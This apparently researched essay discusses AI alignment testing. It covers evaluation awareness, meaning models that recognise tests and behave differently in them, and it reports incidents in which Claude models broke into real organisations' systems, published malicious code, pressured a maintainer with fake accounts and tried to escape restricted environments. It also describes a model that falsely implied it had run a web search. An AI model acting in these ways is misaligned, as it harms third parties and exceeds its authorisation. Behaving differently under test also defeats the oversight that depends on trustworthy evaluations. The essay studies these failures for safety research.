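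When he gave this warning, Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and so had a formal role in overseeing a leading developer. He spoke in the interview as a private citizen.

Christiano had already written in 2022 that powerful AI could plausibly arrive soon and that people might fail to solve alignment even if it turned out to be easy, so the warning was not a late concession to Yudkowsky. He had disagreed with Yudkowsky about how much experiments could teach, and he can still think they teach a great deal if people have time to run them. In the interview he stressed weak security at the companies and the difficulty of slowing down. If a company delayed a dangerous AI, someone might steal it and use it anyway.

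The invented model shows how much the length of testing could matter. Suppose each month of testing removes the same proportion of the remaining faults, and a full programme would catch 99% of all faults. Half the programme would then catch 90%. If every fault could show up in the tests, halving the time would cut the chance of success from 95% to 60%, even though the researchers worked just as well.

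Since nobody can measure v, some people have compared the two men's forecasting records instead. One participant in the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* thought Christiano was only a little ahead, and recalled that he seemed to have lost a bet about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad. A good record in forecasting AI's abilities is only indirect evidence about whether safety tests will carry over to much stronger AI.

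### Comparisons with nuclear technology

Writers on both sides have compared AI with nuclear technology, mostly with reactors and the first atomic bomb. MIRI's list compares a useful superintelligence to a reactor core. The superintelligence could cause a disaster at any moment, and its safety would depend on design properties that people had to maintain.

Yudkowsky's essay also cites the Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. Reactors of its type had run for years, and engineers had a written theory of why they should not explode. But according to a commenter, at least two people had calculated how such a reactor could explode under the conditions that later occurred, and had described this in classified reports. The commenter also said that officials judged the remedy too expensive and told operators to avoid those conditions, but the control system did not display the figure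 they needed to do so. If this account is right, Chernobyl is a better example of Christiano's worry about institutions than of the limits of what people can learn beforehand.

The essay *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* argues that researchers might develop a reliable method of alignment before anyone builds an AI that needs it. It compares this to engineers knowing that a bridge will stand without building it a hundred times, and to physicists working out before the first nuclear test in 1945 that the explosion would not set the atmosphere on fire.

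The physicists were right about the atmosphere, though they could not have safely tested this by experiment. But they had a well-tested theory of the nuclear reactions involved, and nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI's motives change as it grows more capable. Even with good physics, calculation was not always reliable. Hans Bethe, who helped rule out a burning atmosphere, later underestimated the electromagnetic pulse by a factor of more than a thousand.

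A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay used the same fear to argue the opposite. If a bomb of some size might ignite the atmosphere, exploding one a tenth as large, and then one a fifth as large, does not make the full-size test safe. This is correct if scientists record only whether the atmosphere caught fire. If they also measured how quickly the fireball lost heat, and had a theory of how much heat a runaway reaction would need, the small explosions could show how close the full-size bomb would come to starting such a reaction. Experiments on weak AI could provide similar reassurance only if researchers knew what to measure and what level was dangerous.

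None of the works named here compares AI with missiles that nobody could fully test or with the certification of warheads since 1992. The closest parallel in the history of missiles may be David Parnas's argument about missile-defence software, which would have run under real operating conditions for the first time in a nuclear war.

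## Testing AI models that may recognise a test

SDI's software would have responded the same way in a drill as in a war, given the same sensor data. Current AI models work largely from text, and the text of a test often contains signs that it was made up. A model that detects those signs may behave differently in the test than in real use. Nobody has yet tested the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Christiano argue about, but companies already rely on tests like these to decide whether a new model is safe to release.

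### How an alignment test works

A capability test measures what a model can do, while an alignment test looks at what it does when it has some freedom, for instance whether it cheats when a task turns out to be impossible. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses other AI models for much of this testing. One of them, the auditor, gives the model under test a job, some tools and often an obstacle or a temptation. The auditor also writes the messages from colleagues and invents the output of each tool, so any customer database the model deletes is fictional. Another AI model then reads the transcript and grades it.

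Such a test, like a missile flight with a dummy warhead, is safe because it leaves out the dangerous part. The auditor pushes for bad behaviour, so the rates it finds are probably too high for ordinary use. Messages supposedly from people can read as if a machine wrote them. Real work can run much longer than a typical test. After several accidents in 2026, Anthropic said it was adapting its tests to cover runs of thousands of steps and tasks that cannot be completed.

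### Can models tell?

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to come from a test. The score was the chance of rating a random test item as more likely to be a test than a random item from real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and a small human comparison group scored 0.92.

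Needham and colleagues asked models directly whether they were being tested, which measured the models' ability to recognise a test. Later studies looked at whether models suspected a test without being asked. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That figure means little unless we know how often the model suspects a test in real use. A model that voiced the same suspicion in every conversation would score 100% on this measure, but only 0.5 on the one Needham and colleagues used.

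Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, the safety report that accompanies the release, describes a procedure in which an investigator reviews each audit transcript using tools for reading the model's internal activity. A judge then gives a score from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the readings connect an internal sense of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

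These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which criticises the card for giving little information about how the behaviour changed. A model that became more careful when it recognised a test would get the same score as one that became more reckless.

A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did measure a change, using a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. Some runs began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards.

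| Model | Took the shortcut, no added line | Took the shortcut, with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The added line was far blunter than any clue in a normal test, and peralice, who did the work in a couple of days, called the work very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also took almost no shortcuts in most of the other traps that peralice's group had built. It did exploit accidental scoring flaws in a public programming task. That pattern would make sense if the model had learned to avoid things that look like traps without becoming more honest in general.

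### What a voiced suspicion shows

Suppose a model misbehaves at rate a when it treats a situation as a test and at rate b when it does not, and that it treats a share s of the tests as tests. The tests will then show

measured rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

If s is 96%, a is 1% and b is 20%, the tests show misbehaviour in 1.8% of runs, although the rate in real use could be close to 20%. If s is still 96% but a is 30% and b is 5%, the tests show misbehaviour in 29% of runs, and real use is much safer than the tests suggest. Testers cannot tell from s which case they are in.

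Testers could look only at the runs in which the model voiced no suspicion of being tested, which would be about 40 in 1,000. If the model behaved well in all 40, they could say with 90% confidence that it misbehaves in fewer than 5.6% of such runs, whereas 1,000 clean runs would lower that limit to 0.23%. Even the 5.6% limit is optimistic, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down, and the 40 runs may come from scenarios that offered little temptation to misbehave.

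In the summer of 2026, several models did harm while treating real systems as part of a test. Most discussion of test recognition assumes instead that models do less harm when they recognise a test, because they behave well to pass it.

### Real systems mistaken for a test

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It found the cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic added a fourth case that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

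The tests all came from the same outside partner. In each, the model had to break into a fictional company and find a piece of secret information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models ran for between 10 and 34 hours without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its public products.

| Model | What it did | How its written reasoning described the target | How the run ended |
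|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public repository, then entered a security company's database | Part of a simulated internet | Time ran out while it was preparing another attempt |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | Part of a replica of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | In the worst run, downloaded a real company's user data and deleted a record | Real, but part of the exercise | It lost access |
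| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside system and read one person's information | Part of the exercise | It used up its allowance of text |

The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and then tried eight times to give up, but another configuration error kept the task open. None of the models tried to hide what it had done, and none pursued a goal beyond the exercise.

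In July Anthropic said these looked more like operational failures than misalignment, because the models apparently believed their targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

### Did the stated belief matter?

The change of mind came largely from experiments on the transcripts. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run by itself to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% as real. It could recognise the evidence, but during the task it kept explaining it away.

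The researchers also replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the software, editing the preceding text to make it clearer that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when the text said outright that the system was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

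In replays, reminding Mythos 5 which systems the exercise covered stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before the next step, and 40% of the time when the model had taken three more steps since the reminder. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's recent actions outweigh its instructions.

The stated belief mattered more for the internal research model. It stopped every time when the researchers began its reasoning with a sentence saying the target was real, and never when the sentence said the internet was simulated. With no sentence added, it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from the point where it had originally stopped, so the original stop may have been luck.

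Permission was the important factor for Opus 4.7. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model interacted with the company's systems from 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction cut it to zero. Evidence that the company was real made no difference, since the model's output had already identified it as real.

The belief that "this is only a simulation" can therefore affect behaviour in one model but not in another that also states it. Researchers can find out whether it does only by changing the belief and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. Counting how often a model voices the belief would not have revealed the difference. Anthropic suggests that models say this so readily because much of their training takes place in simulated environments, where it is true, so they may lean towards it whenever they are unsure.

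UK AISI also had an incident with Mythos 5 in July, this time after testers had deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

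The institute's researchers then rebuilt the test as a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less prominent problems. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model wrote that nothing was real.

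After these incidents, it seems right to count bad behaviour against a model even if it recognised the test, because a model that excuses harm in a simulation can also mistake the real world for one. Good behaviour in a test the model recognised is much weaker evidence in its favour.

### What the earlier tests had missed

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 before releasing it in June 2026, but the results did not indicate misalignment this severe. The tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and could not be solved within the rules. This gap resembles the overlooked gate in a warhead assessment because running the existing tests more times would not have filled it.

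The tests were also too coarse to settle a decision about training. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5, one of them trained partly on exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The version trained without these exercises did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but by no more than the usual variation between training runs, and staff found it much more pleasant to use. Anthropic released that version but now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake, because in a later experiment a version trained with more of them was much less likely to explain away inconvenient evidence.

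### Making tests more like use

One way to make a test realistic is to base it on real events. For *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025), OpenAI researchers took ordinary ChatGPT conversations with the identifying details removed, deleted the last reply and had a new model write another. Models voiced suspicion of being tested much less often than in invented scenarios. The method also showed that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web-browsing tool as a calculator while giving the impression that it had searched for something.

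Anthropic did something similar with its incidents, putting newer models into the original transcripts just before the harm. The table gives the approximate share of replays in which each model did not take the harmful step.

| Transcript | Model from the incident | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Internal research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | 48% | 82% |

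A company with only the first transcript would have concluded that Opus 5 was the safest of these models, while a company with only the second would have thought Opus 5 was no better than the model that caused the incident. The replays also lasted a single step and began with another model's actions, which Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 might never have taken.

Anthropic had its auditor build complete imitations of the incidents to see what the newer models would do from the start. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. In another set of imitations, the models could finish a programming task only by breaking out of a restricted environment. Mythos 5 tried to break out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic's figures show that an older model, Sonnet 4.6, tried more often than Mythos 5, in 70% of runs, although Anthropic says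 that Mythos 5 did worst in all these imitations.

Whenever Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in the simulated hacking exercise, it had correctly written that the environment was simulated. Those runs cannot show how often either model would mistake a real network for a simulation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the British institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

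Reading a model's internal activity might help settle such disputes, because it does not depend on what the model writes. In the Mythos 5 incident, the written reasoning described the environment as simulated at 234 steps. At 44 of those steps, a tool that translates internal activity into sentences produced text describing something as real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence, since the tool's output is sometimes fabricated.

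Researchers can also suppress the internal activity associated with recognising a test and see whether behaviour gets worse. When Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misbehaviour rose somewhat in some tests. It ran similar experiments on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. These experiments come closest to estimating the difference between a and b, which cheema wants published for each new model. The estimate depends on suppressing the right activity without disturbing anything else.

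### METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses catastrophic risk, argues that severe misalignment broadly affecting a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the training actually used, and the alignment tests. None of these by itself supports a conclusion stronger than "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

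Combining them into "very unlikely" is reasonable if they would not all fail for the same reason, such as successive models recognising similar tests. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. After the incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that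 its methods would have revealed a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could see.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or censor the review but removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. METR (2026) had already worried in March, when reviewing a report on Claude Opus 4.6, that recognition of tests weakened the company's alignment assessments.

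An argument from limited capability holds whatever the model's motives are, provided the model is not hiding its abilities. But the argument weakens as models become more capable, and Anthropic would then have to rely more on the alignment tests that METR found inadequate.
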